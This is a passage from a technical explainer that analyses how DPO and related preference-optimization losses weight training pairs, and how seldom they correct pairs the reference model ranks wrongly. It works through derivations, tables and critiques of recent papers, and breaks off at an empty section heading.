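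Some weighting of this kind is necessary. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without it and found that the language model could degenerate. Without the weight, the loss is $-m$, which has no minimum, so every pair keeps updating the policy at full strength however far apart its two responses already are. DPO's weight shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference model in the direction of the label.

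### Every pair starts at one half

Since $d = 0$ when training starts, the weight is $\sigma(0) = 1/2$ for every pair. A pair with a reference margin of −100, which the model ranks wrongly, therefore starts with the same weight as one with a reference margin of +100, which it ranks correctly.

The updates can still differ in size. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), whose paper *SimPO* introduced a loss of that name without a reference model, point out that longer responses get larger updates under DPO because their log-probabilities sum over more tokens. The content of the responses also matters. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified DPO in which each response has a fixed feature vector. The first update is β/2 times the average difference between the chosen and rejected feature vectors, so the choice of rejected responses can affect it only through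 those vectors.

Cai and colleagues also tested whether it helps to choose rejected responses that have a high probability under the reference model. To train a 14-billion-parameter student to code, they sampled several wrong answers per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and kept the chosen responses fixed. The student solved 63.1% of held-out problems when they favoured wrong answers with a low probability per token under the reference model, and 61.9% when they favoured those with a high one. The difference is small, but it goes against the intuition that a pair is most useful when the reference model ranks it wrongly. They argue that likely wrong answers tend to share most of their features with the correct answer, which leaves little to contrast.

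The weight is exactly one half only for the first batch. In a typical run, such as those in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* by Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), the policy trains once on each of about 61,000 pairs, in batches of 128, which takes about 480 updates. Before the policy trains on a pair in a later batch, the updates on other pairs have changed that pair's relative margin and therefore its weight. The weight can also differ from one half at the start if the reference model is not the initial policy, as in Yuan and colleagues' main experiments with their own variant of DPO.

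### Premature satisfaction

For a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly, with a reference margin of −3, the table shows how the weight changes as the policy margin rises from −3.

| Policy margin | Relative margin | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.475 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.450 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.047 | 0.426 |
| +1 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.401 |

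The weight starts to fall as soon as the policy improves on the reference model, even if the policy still prefers the rejected response. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. Their example is the third row at β = 1, where the rejected response is still $e$ times (about 2.7 times) as likely as the chosen one, but the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.119. When the relative margin $d$ is positive, the weight is at most $e^{-\beta d}$, so it shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. Premature satisfaction is a serious concern in principle because negative reference margins are common.

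The three-response example from the discussion of SFT makes it possible to count the cost in training steps. Each response there has its own score, and the derivative of the policy margin is +1 with respect to the chosen response's score, −1 with respect to the rejected one's, and 0 with respect to the rest. A step of size η therefore raises the margin by $2\eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta d)$. Treating the steps as small, the number needed to reach a relative margin $d$ is

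$$\frac{\beta d + e^{\beta d} - 1}{2\eta\beta^2}$$

At β = 1 and η = 0.1, the policy margin takes about 110 steps to rise from −3 to zero. It would take 30 steps if the weight stayed at one half. A reference-free version of the loss, which sets the reference margin to zero in the formula and so has the weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$, takes about 20.

Real training differs from this when the policy trains on each pair only once. Before that update, the pair's relative margin can grow only through what the policy learns from other pairs. A pair that resembles many others is therefore likely to have a reduced weight by the time the policy trains on it, while an unusual pair probably still has a weight near one half.

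### Scale decides how strong the effect is

At β = 0.1, the same margins of −3 and −1 give a weight of 0.450, which is 90% of the starting value. If the margins are ten times larger, −30 under the reference model and −10 under the policy, the weight at β = 0.1 is 0.119 again, because it depends only on the product of β and the relative margin.

Developers rarely use β = 1 with summed log-probabilities. Yuan and colleagues chose between 0.01 and 0.1 in their experiments with standard losses. At β = 0.01, the example pair would have a weight of 0.495. The gradient is also multiplied by β, which makes it smaller, but AdamW, the optimiser they used, largely cancels this scaling. The update therefore depends mainly on the relative weights of different pairs.

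When the policy margin reaches zero, the ranking becomes correct and the weight is $\sigma(\beta m_{\text{ref}})$. This value summarizes how much of the push remains at that point. The last column below compares DPO with the reference-free loss on the three-response example, using the same β and step size.

| β times the size of the negative reference margin | DPO weight when the policy margin reaches zero | Steps DPO needs, relative to the reference-free loss |
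| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.426 | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 0.269 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 0.047 | 5.6 times |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 25 times |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 2,000 times |

At β = 0.1, the rows correspond to reference margins from −3 to −100. Margins near the bottom of the table can come from differences in length rather than a strong preference for bad answers. At an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, a chosen response that is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one has a reference margin of about −100 from length alone. DPO will almost never reverse such a ranking, and reversing it is probably undesirable. For responses of similar length, a negative margin of a few units at β = 0.1 means that the DPO update weakens only slightly before the ranking is corrected.

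When log-probabilities are divided by response length, the *Olmo 3* setting of β = 5 is equivalent to β = 0.01 on summed log-probabilities if both responses have 500 tokens. A summed reference margin of −50 then leaves a weight of 0.38 when the ranking becomes correct. Whether premature satisfaction matters in a given training run therefore depends on the size of the reference margins as well as their sign, on β, and on how the loss treats length.

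### A very negative reference margin doesn't by itself make the gradient small

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the gradient for such pairs is small when the reference margin is at or below $-\Delta r/\beta$, where $\Delta r$ is the true difference in reward. It also states that the gradient shrinks further as the policy improves. The relative margin at the optimum is exactly $\Delta r/\beta$, so with a reference margin this low, even the optimal policy doesn't prefer the chosen response.

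The first half of this is false at the start of training, because the weight depends on $d$, which is zero then. A reference margin of −300 therefore gives a weight of one half, like any other. The claim would be true if the policy margin stayed fixed, at −1 for instance, while the reference margin became more negative. But the policy starts from the reference model, so the two margins are equal at first. The second half is correct. As the relative margin grows, the weight falls, and it can become tiny before the policy margin reaches zero if β times the reference margin is large enough in magnitude.

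Yang and colleagues define an "undesirable solution space" of policies whose margin is negative but above the reference margin. They argue that DPO can become trapped there because its gradient weakens as the margin approaches zero. How much it weakens depends on the pair. If the reference margin is exactly $-\Delta r/\beta$, the gradient weight at a margin of zero is $\sigma(-\Delta r)$, which is 0.27 for a reward difference of 1 and 0.05 for a difference of 3. The initial weight is 0.5, so more than half of it remains in the first case.

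"Trapped" is also too strong if the label always favours the same response. The weight is then positive at every finite margin, and on this pair alone the policy would eventually cross zero, although the formula above shows that the wait can be extremely long. Conflicting labels can make it stop for good. If a share $p$ of the labels on a pair favours the response with the higher reward, the average push on its margin is proportional to

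$$p\,\sigma(-\beta d) - (1-p)\,\sigma(\beta d) = p - \sigma(\beta d)$$

The average update on the pair is zero when $\sigma(\beta d) = p$, where $p$ is the fraction of labels that favor the chosen response. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, $\beta d = 2$ and $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88. So if 88% of raters preferred the chosen response and the data contained their labels in that proportion, a policy margin of −1 would minimize the DPO loss on this pair. The many labels favoring the chosen response would each have a weight of 0.12, and the few opposing labels would each have a weight of 0.88, so their contributions to the update would cancel.

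Premature satisfaction and an optimum with a negative policy margin are thus separate causes of a persistent wrong ranking. More training helps with the first, which only slows the update, but not with the second once the policy has reached the optimum. They are hard to tell apart in a training log because in both cases the relative margin is positive, the policy margin is negative, and neither changes much. The second cause can occur even when each pair has only one label, as in most datasets, because similar pairs can have conflicting labels and a network that treats those pairs alike will partly average the labels.

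### The same pair under other losses

Several other losses keep the direction of DPO's update and change only its weight. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) groups DPO, identity preference optimization (IPO) and a hinge loss called SLiC into one family, where each loss is a function $f$ of the scaled relative margin $\beta d$ and the update weight is $-f'(\beta d)$. Reference-free losses use the policy margin instead of the relative margin.

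The table shows the weight at the first step and after the policy has improved, for the three combinations of β and margins above. Each column heading gives the reference margin, then the current policy margin. Losses differ in overall scale, so the change within a cell is more informative than a comparison down a column.

| Loss | Update weight | β = 1, margins −3 and −1 | β = 0.1, margins −3 and −1 | β = 0.1, margins −30 and −10 |
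| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | $\sigma(-\beta d)$ | 0.5 → 0.119 | 0.5 → 0.450 | 0.5 → 0.119 |
| IPO | $1 - 2\beta d$ | 1 → −3 | 1 → 0.6 | 1 → −3 |
| Hinge on the relative margin | 1 if $\beta d < 1$, otherwise 0 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| Reference-free logistic | $\sigma(-\beta m)$ | 0.953 → 0.731 | 0.574 → 0.525 | 0.953 → 0.731 |
| Hinge on the policy margin | 1 if $m$ is below a positive threshold, otherwise 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

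The reference-free logistic loss gives a pair a weight above one half for as long as the policy ranks it wrongly, a property people often attribute to DPO. But at β = 0.1 and a policy margin of −1, that weight is only 0.525, compared with 0.450 for DPO. When β and the margins are small, the two losses give this pair similar weights.

IPO's weight is negative in two of the three settings, so it pushes the policy back towards the rejected response. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) introduced IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* to address a different problem. If every label on a pair favours the same response, the Bradley–Terry model fits best with an infinite difference in reward, and no value of β then keeps the policy near the reference model. Labels are often unanimous when there are few of them. When 80% of raters prefer a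 response, three randomly chosen raters all prefer it about half of the time.

IPO avoids the infinite reward by maximising the probability of winning a comparison, which can't exceed 1, in place of its log-odds. At the optimum, the relative margin of two responses is the difference between their average win rates, divided by β. To learn this from individual labels, the loss averages two squared errors, $(d - 1/\beta)^2$ and $d^2$, one for each order in which the pair can appear. Up to a constant, the average is

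$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(d - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Multiplying this by $\beta^2$ gives the weight in the table and puts it on the same scale as the other losses. IPO's loss is smallest at a finite relative margin, and its gradient changes sign beyond that point. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes this as the source of IPO's regularisation, which the minimiser of DPO's loss on a finite dataset lacks.

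Chen and colleagues rewrite the IPO loss to show that its target for the policy margin is the reference margin plus $1/(2\beta)$. At β = 1 the example pair has a target of −2.5, so IPO lowers a policy margin of −1 even though the pair is still wrongly ranked. At β = 0.1 the target is +2 and IPO corrects the pair, but a pair with a reference margin of −30 has a target of −25 and stays wrongly ranked. For IPO to rank all pairs correctly at its minimum, $1/(2\beta)$ has to exceed the size of the most negative reference margin in the dataset. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises the use of the same target increase for all pairs, because it amplifies the signal on pairs with a small true difference in reward and dampens it on pairs with a large one. The increase also doesn't depend on how wrong the initial ranking is.

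A hinge loss pushes with constant strength up to a threshold and then stops. If the loss uses the relative margin, as $\max(0, 1 - \beta d)$, the example pair at β = 1 gets no push once the policy margin rises above −2. SLiC-HF, in the form given by Meng and colleagues, applies the hinge to the policy margin instead, so the hinge pushes at full strength until the policy prefers the chosen response by the required amount. SLiC-HF also adds an SFT term on the chosen response.

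SimPO is a reference-free logistic loss with two additions. It averages log-probabilities over tokens, and it subtracts a target margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \pi(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Its gradient has the form

$$-\beta\, \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \pi(y_r \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \pi(y_c \mid x) + \gamma\right) \left(\frac{\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|} - \frac{\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_r \mid x)}{|y_r|}\right)$$

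Meng and colleagues say that this weight is higher when the policy gives the rejected response the higher likelihood. That is correct for likelihood per token, but the effect is small at the settings they recommend, with β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose both responses have 100 tokens, β = 2 and γ = 1. A policy margin of −10 gives a weight of 0.77, and a margin of +10 gives 0.69. The weight falls to one half only at a margin of +50, where the average log-probabilities per token differ by γ/β = 0.5. So SimPO avoids premature satisfaction mostly by giving a large weight to nearly every pair, including many that the policy already ranks correctly.

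All the logistic losses above give more weight to a pair the more negative its margin is. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, derive a loss that doesn't. It applies a sigmoid to the relative margin without taking the logarithm, and its weight is $\sigma(\beta d)\,\sigma(-\beta d)$, multiplied by a factor for how clear-cut preferences are on the prompt. Without that factor, the weight is 0.25 at $\beta d = 0$ and 0.105 at both +2 and −2, so it falls as the policy's margin moves away from the reference model's in either direction. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs, this loss won 36.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical prompts, against 32.6% for DPO. On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, it scored 39.3% and DPO scored 41.2%. These mixed results don't clearly show that a loss has to put its largest weight on the pairs the model ranks most wrongly,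 even when "wrongly" refers to the relative margin.

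## How often models rank pairs wrongly, and how seldom DPO corrects them

In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured how far reference margins lie below zero in practice and how many pairs cross zero during a training run. Their results remain the usual starting point.

### Public models before and after preference tuning

Chen and colleagues surveyed open models and found that well-known tuned models mostly rank fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. They took random samples of 1,000 examples from six datasets and computed the log-probability of every response under each model. Their published results cover 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to models of about 7 billion parameters. Four of the 14 were trained with DPO or RLHF. The table gives the lowest and highest ranking accuracy among the 14 models on five of the datasets.

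| Dataset | Origin of the labels | Accuracy by total log-probability | Accuracy by average per token | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF, test split | Crowdworkers | 45.5–46.7% | 49.5–52.9% | 50% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test split | Votes and timing of Reddit comments | 23.1–24.8% | 40.6–45.3% | 50% |
| Alpaca Farm, validation split without ties | Four raters per pair | 39.1–42.1% | 49.8–55.6% | 50% |
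| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | Synthetic data | 65.9–79.6% | 56.6–95.1% | 50% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 1.2–1.8% | 2.1–3.5% | 4.2% |

Models appear to do far worse on UltraFeedback than on the other datasets because it has four responses per prompt, and a ranking counts as correct only if all four are in the right order. Random guessing would achieve this one time in 24 on average.

Ranking accuracy varies very little between models. On HH-RLHF, GPT-2 ranks 46.0% of the test pairs correctly by total log-probability, and Zephyr-7B, a much stronger model tuned with DPO, ranks 46.5% correctly. The survey includes two models both before and after DPO. On HH-RLHF, by the same measure, DPO changed Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 46.2% to 46.5% and Tulu-2-7B's from 46.7% to 46.1%. On Alpaca Farm, it raised their accuracies by 0.6 and 0.2 points. A change of 0.6 points in a sample of 1,000 is a net change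 of six examples.

These comparisons don't show that DPO fails on the pairs it trains on. Chen and colleagues point out that many of the models have no documented training data, so nobody can tell which of the datasets, if any, a given model trained on.

Accuracies based on total log-probability are also below chance. A model whose probabilities were unrelated to the labels would get about 50%, but all 14 models get about 24% on Stanford Human Preferences. Length is the likely reason. If a model always gave the shorter response the higher total, its accuracy would equal the share of pairs in which the chosen response is shorter, which is the same for every model. This would explain both the low accuracies and the narrow ranges across models. Averaging over tokens brings accuracy on HH-RLHF and Alpaca Farm to roughly chance or slightly above.

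Synthetic Instruct GPT-J is the exception, with 13 of the 14 models ranking more than 80% of its pairs correctly by average log-probability. Even GPT-2, which has had no preference training, ranks 81.5% correctly. The better responses in this dataset are presumably also more predictable, so a model can rank them correctly without learning anything about preferences.

### The gap to the idealised accuracy

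Chen and colleagues also estimated an idealised ranking accuracy, which a policy would reach if it exactly minimised the DPO loss and the true share of raters preferring each response were known. They calculated it on Alpaca Farm as the median over five values of β between 0.01 and 10. The four preference-tuned models fall short of it by 19 to 59 percentage points. The gap is smallest for Gemma-7B-IT when responses are ranked by average log-probability (54% against an idealised 73%) and largest for Llama-2-7B-Chat when they are ranked by total log-probability (40% against 99%).

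The upper end of this range is doubtful because the calculation treats a unanimous vote of four raters as a preference of about 99.9%, yet small groups are often unanimous by chance.

The results for total log-probability are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Idealised accuracy is lowest at the largest β. At β = 10, even a 99.9% preference raises the optimal policy margin only 0.69 above the reference margin. Yet for three of the four models, the reported idealised accuracy is at least 90% for every β. Before preference tuning, the models rank only about 42% of these pairs correctly, so reaching 90% would require almost half of all pairs to have a reference margin between −0.69 and zero. Margins between whole responses usually vary by tens of units, so this is very unlikely. The gaps by average log-probability don't have this problem, and most of them are still above 40 points.

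### How many pairs flip during training

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, first with SFT and then with DPO, using three random seeds per model. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia for five passes through the data and Llama for one. To see how DPO changed the rankings, they followed a random sample of 1,000 training pairs and sorted them into four groups by whether the reference model and the current policy ranked each pair correctly.

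DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the point of lowest validation loss. This figure comes from one seed of Pythia-2.8B. Chen and colleagues plot the other runs and say those runs reproduce the main results.

The DPO loss still fell steadily, mostly because the relative margin grew on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. Some pairs went from correctly to incorrectly ranked. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after the validation loss had started to climb, when the model was overfitting.

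The effect on overall accuracy is therefore small. Before any fine-tuning, Pythia-2.8B ranks 53% of the HH-RLHF training pairs wrongly by total log-probability. If SFT leaves that share about the same, correcting fewer than 10% of these pairs raises accuracy by at most 5.3 points, and the pairs that go from right to wrong reduce this gain.

Premature satisfaction may not be the main cause. For most seeds of GPT-2 and Pythia, validation loss was lowest after one pass through the training pairs. A simpler explanation is that one pass changes most margins only slightly compared with the change needed to correct the ranking.

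### The loss at which a pair flips

Chen and colleagues explain the low flip rate with a theorem. It states that a policy ranks a pair correctly if and only if its DPO loss on that pair satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(-\beta\, m_{\text{ref}})$$

This holds because, for a fixed reference margin $m_{\text{ref}}$, the loss $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m - m_{\text{ref}})\big)$ falls as the policy margin $m$ rises. At $m = 0$ the loss equals the right-hand side above, so it is at or below that value exactly when $m \ge 0$.

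The table shows how far the loss has to fall from its starting value of 0.693 before a wrongly ranked pair flips.

| Reference margin | Threshold at β = 0.1 | Threshold at β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 0.554 | 0.678 |
| −10 | 0.313 | 0.644 |
| −50 | 0.0067 | 0.474 |

A loss of 0.313 on a pair means that DPO's implicit reward gives the label a probability of 73% under the Bradley–Terry model. A loss of 0.0067 means a probability of 99.3%, which the implicit reward has to reach at β = 0.1 before the policy reverses a reference margin of −50.

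With the theorem, difficult pairs are easy to find before training, since the threshold depends only on β and the reference model. The theorem also explains why a pair's loss poorly predicts whether the policy ranks it correctly. When Chen and colleagues plotted the loss of 1,000 training pairs against their reference margins, the pairs that the tuned policy ranked correctly were mostly those the reference model had already ranked correctly.

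They also conclude that even mild errors in the reference model can make a correction "virtually impossible". The theorem doesn't establish that. It gives the loss value at which a pair's ranking flips, but it doesn't involve gradient descent, the learning rate or the number of steps, so it can't show that training will fail to reach that value.

Any loss that falls as the policy margin rises has a threshold of this kind. Under the reference-free logistic loss with β = 0.1, a pair with a margin of −50 starts with a loss of 5.007, and its ranking flips when the loss reaches 0.693. Under DPO, the loss starts at 0.693 and the ranking flips at 0.0067. Although DPO's threshold is much lower, the policy margin has to rise by 50 in both cases. The two losses weight the updates differently along the way.

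### Measurements from 2026

Two of the papers already mentioned report reference margins for newer models. Yuan and colleagues computed them on the UltraFeedback training pairs for Llama-3-8B after pretraining, after SFT, and after tuning with SimPO. Even the SimPO model had a negative margin on about 45% of pairs, and the other two had negative margins on more. A 45% error rate is much better than the UltraFeedback results in the first table because the models only had to order two responses, but it is still close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

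Yuan and colleagues see this as a limit on what a better reference model can achieve, because SimPO is designed to make the policy rank pairs correctly. But SimPO trains the average log-probability per token, and they judged the rankings by total log-probability, so SimPO had probably ranked some of the 45% correctly by its own measure.

They also tracked ranking accuracy on held-out pairs during a DPO run that started from the SFT version, and it ended at 55.9%. With the same settings, a variant of DPO that ignores negative reference margins ended at 60.4%. Each number comes from a single run. The SFT version ranks fewer than 55% of the training pairs correctly, so DPO's final accuracy is consistent with a small improvement, although it was measured on held-out pairs rather than training pairs.

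Yuan and colleagues cite a related result from Meng, Xia and Chen's work on SimPO. After DPO, ranking two responses by implicit reward gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood only about half the time.

Yang and colleagues measured the spread of reference margins as well as their sign. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback labelled by a reward model, the standard deviation was 46.69. They compared this with the reward correction $\Delta r/\beta$, the relative margin at the optimum, which averaged 0.20 at β = 0.1. On 45.5% of pairs, the correction was too small to make the optimal policy margin positive.

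If reference margins are normally distributed around zero with this standard deviation, and a DPO run at β = 0.1 lowers the loss on every pair to 0.5, then every margin rises by 4.3 and about 7% of the wrongly ranked pairs flip. To flip half of them, every margin has to rise by about 31, which means lowering the loss to 0.042. The model and dataset differ from those of Chen and colleagues, and real margins are unlikely to be exactly normal or to rise by equal amounts, but the estimate agrees well with their flip rate of under 10%. At β = 0.01, a loss of 0.5 would mean a rise of 43 and would flip about two thirds of the wrongly ranked pairs. But the policy has to move ten times as far to reach that loss, so equal losses at different values of β represent very different amounts of training.

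The mean correction of 0.20 is less convincing. At β = 0.1 it implies a mean reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would then prefer the chosen response only 50.5% of the time, which would make the labels almost pure noise. Yet Yang and colleagues raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 13.5% to 25.1% by training it on this dataset with DPO. The reward model's scores are probably on a smaller scale than the log-odds that the formula requires.

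With a more plausible reward difference of 1, which corresponds to a 73% preference, the correction is 10. Under the same normal distribution, that would be too small to fix the ranking of about 42% of all pairs. With a difference of 3, or a 95% preference, the share falls to about 26%. At β = 0.1, the corrections are therefore smaller than the spread, but not by the factor of more than 200 implied by the published numbers.

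### Pairs that improve but stay wrong

Yang and colleagues also tracked how the share of pairs with a positive relative margin and a negative policy margin changed during training. For this experiment, they deliberately made the reference models worse by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset. They then ran DPO on the remaining pairs with their original labels. The reference margin was negative on 53.2%, 56.9% and 60.1% of pairs respectively.

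The original model ranked about 46% of pairs wrongly, and fine-tuning on the rejected responses from 40% of the data raised that share by only about 14 points. SFT tends to raise the probability of similar responses together, which would explain the small change.

The share of pairs that have improved but are still ranked wrongly starts at zero. It rises early in training, stays below roughly 35%, and then falls as some of these pairs become correctly ranked. Yang and colleagues report that many pairs remain in this group under DPO, while their own loss, which adds a margin, moves most of them out.

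A high share is partly a good sign, because a wrongly ranked pair joins this group as soon as it improves at all. The early rise therefore shows DPO moving pairs in the right direction. A pair leaves the group when its ranking flips, but also when it slips back below its reference margin, so a falling share isn't a direct count of flips.

The share alone can't confirm Yang and colleagues' claim that the remaining pairs' margins are trapped just below zero, because it counts a margin of −0.1 the same as one of −60. If the altered reference models' margins are spread as widely as the original's, most of the remaining pairs are probably well below zero. The distribution of policy margins at the end of training would show whether the claim is right.

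### Length, labels and model size

The flip rate and the 2026 measurements all use total log-probabilities. Length alone could produce the spread that Yang and colleagues found, since at an average of −0.5 per token, 93 extra tokens lower a total by about 46. The examples that Chen and colleagues print also suggest that length matters, because the responses are much longer in the pairs that are hardest to flip than in the easy ones. Measuring the flip rate only on pairs whose responses are similar in length would show much better how often DPO fails to correct a real preference for the worse response.

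Wrong labels also lower measured accuracy. If 27% of labels are wrong, as with a single rater and a reward gap of 1 on every pair, a policy that ranks every pair by its true reward scores only 73%. One that ranks 70% of pairs correctly scores

$$0.7 \times 0.73 + 0.3 \times 0.27 \approx 0.59$$

provided that its mistakes are independent of the raters'. So an accuracy just under 60% on single-rater data could come from a fairly good ranking. Noise of this kind can't push a policy that is better than chance below 50%, though, so it doesn't account for the 46% on HH-RLHF or the 24% on Stanford Human Preferences. The flip rate is also hard to interpret without knowing the label quality, because some of the pairs that DPO left unchanged may be mislabelled. Chen and colleagues found that the easy pairs generally had a chosen response that was unambiguously better, which suggests that the difficult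 ones include more near ties.

All of these measurements come from small models. Chen and colleagues measured models of up to about 7 billion parameters and used a single dataset for their training runs, which they list as a limitation. The 2026 measurements are for Llama-3 models with 8 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues also trained a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, but they report its win rates against other models, not its rankings of pairs.

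It is unclear whether much larger models would do better. In the survey of open models, ranking by total log-probability was almost equally accurate on HH-RLHF for GPT-2 and for models of about 7 billion parameters. On Synthetic Instruct GPT-J, accuracy rose from 66% for GPT-2 to between 75% and 80% for the larger models. Greater size seems to help when the better response is also the more predictable one, which depends on the dataset.

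## Whether DPO should correct every ranking, and losses that make it do so

DPO leaves most wrongly ranked pairs uncorrected, but that is a failure only if a perfectly trained policy would rank them correctly. Such a policy wouldn't always do so, because the objective that DPO shares with RLHF trades reward against distance from the reference model. For some pairs, the policy that best balances the two still gives the worse response more probability.

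### The best policy for one pair

Suppose a share α of all raters prefers the chosen response. Chen and colleagues derive the policy that perfectly optimises either DPO or RLHF when α is known and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

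The optimum multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that depends only on β and on how many raters agree with the label. In terms of margins, the optimal policy margin is

$$m^* = m_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

This is positive only if α exceeds $\sigma(-\beta m_{\text{ref}})$. With β = 0.1 and a reference margin of −10, the threshold is 73%. The table shows one pair above this threshold and one below it. In both pairs, the reference model gives the rejected response about 22,000 times the probability of the chosen one.

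| Raters who prefer the chosen response | Factor applied to the odds | Optimal policy margin | Odds under the optimal policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 58 | −5.9 | 380 to 1 for the rejected response |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | +12.0 | 158,000 to 1 for the chosen response |

The 60% pair stays wrongly ranked because correcting it would add more KL penalty than reward. Suppose these two responses are the only ones possible. A policy that always gives the chosen response has a KL divergence of 10 from the reference model, which is a penalty of 1 at β = 0.1. The reward difference is the log-odds of the preference, so always giving the chosen response adds about 2.20 in reward for the 90% pair, which exceeds the penalty, but only about 0.41 for the 60% pair.

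There are good reasons not to correct every ranking. The reference model's margin between two responses reflects their length and wording as well as their quality, and a slight majority among raters is weak evidence that the better response should also be the more probable string. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model's odds as the prior and the raters' preferences as the evidence.

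But this defence depends on the quality of the reference model and the choice of β. If two responses have the same length and one is harmful, the prior is hard to accept as a justification for odds of 380 to 1 in favour of the harmful one. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the dividing line for a reference margin of −10 from 73% to 52%. Developers usually choose β by trying a few values and comparing validation losses or benchmark scores, so the optimum isn't an independent standard for which rankings a policy should correct.

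Most published datasets don't give the share of raters behind a label, so they rarely show which side of the line a pair falls on. Chen and colleagues warn against treating a single rater's vote as α = 1, which would require the policy to reverse any negative reference margin, however large.

### Do DPO and RLHF have different objectives?

Yang and colleagues see a flaw in DPO itself because a low DPO loss doesn't guarantee what they call absolute alignment with human preferences. Pair A in the earlier table of invented log-probabilities shows that the loss can be low without such alignment.

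Their main theorem makes a stronger claim. It states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if every pair in the data satisfies

$$m_{\text{ref}} > -\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

where Δr is the difference in true reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Δr equals log(α/(1−α)), so this is the same dividing line as before. According to the theorem, a single pair that the RLHF optimum ranks wrongly is enough to break the equivalence.

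Yang and colleagues first locate the problem in the step of DPO's derivation that puts the reward into the Bradley–Terry model. That step rests on

$$\sigma(\Delta r) = \sigma\big(\beta(m^* - m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

which is an identity. It contains only the relative margin, so it holds whether $m^*$ is positive or negative. In an appendix they concede this and say that their condition concerns the equivalence of the objectives. Their argument there is that the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy margin rises, so its minimum lies at an infinite margin, while the RLHF optimum is finite and can be negative.

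The proof reaches different conclusions for the two kinds of pair because it makes different assumptions about their labels. For pairs that satisfy the condition, it treats the RLHF optimum as the maximum-likelihood fit to Bradley–Terry preferences, which requires a share 1 − α of the labels to favour the other response. For a pair that violates the condition, it assumes that every label favours the chosen response, then shows that raising the policy margin slightly above the RLHF optimum lowers the DPO loss. This calculation never uses the fact that the condition is violated, so it also works for a pair with a reference margin of +10.

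For α = 0.6, the two assumptions about labels give the following losses.

| Labels in the data | DPO loss at the RLHF optimum | DPO loss after raising β times the margin by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All favour the chosen response | 0.511 | 0.219 |
| 60% favour the chosen response, 40% the other | 0.673 | 0.782 |

DPO and RLHF agree if the labels occur in their true proportions, because moving away from the RLHF optimum then raises the loss, but they disagree if all labels favor the same response. The reference margin affects neither result, so the theorem's "only if" doesn't hold.

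The case of unanimous labels doesn't support the complaint about alignment either. The minimum of the DPO loss then has an infinite policy margin and ranks the pair correctly, while the RLHF optimum leaves it wrong. Unanimous labels do separate DPO from RLHF, but they do so on every pair, and IPO was designed to address this problem.

Only the theorem's inequality remains, and it identifies the pairs that the shared optimum ranks wrongly. This is useful because better optimisation won't fix these pairs, so a developer who wants them corrected has to change β, the reference model or the loss. But the limitation applies to KL-regularised RLHF as much as to DPO. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also prefers the rejected response on such pairs, and call this the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty.

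They argue that RLHF at least makes the trade-off explicit, while DPO's loss curve doesn't reveal a problem. This is a fair criticism of common practice, since training logs usually report reward accuracy rather than ranking accuracy. But developers can easily log the policy margin too, because the DPO loss already requires both of the policy's log-probabilities. An RLHF reward curve doesn't show how the policy ranks particular pairs either.

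Yang and colleagues also describe DPO as a ranking loss whose target margin can be negative. As β goes to infinity, the DPO loss divided by β approaches $\max(0, m_{\text{ref}} - m)$, which is zero as soon as the policy margin $m$ exceeds the reference margin. This limit is a poor guide to ordinary training, because when the policy is slightly above its reference margin, the gradient at β = 0.1 is still almost as large as it was at the start of training, rather than zero.

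### Ranking accuracy and win rate

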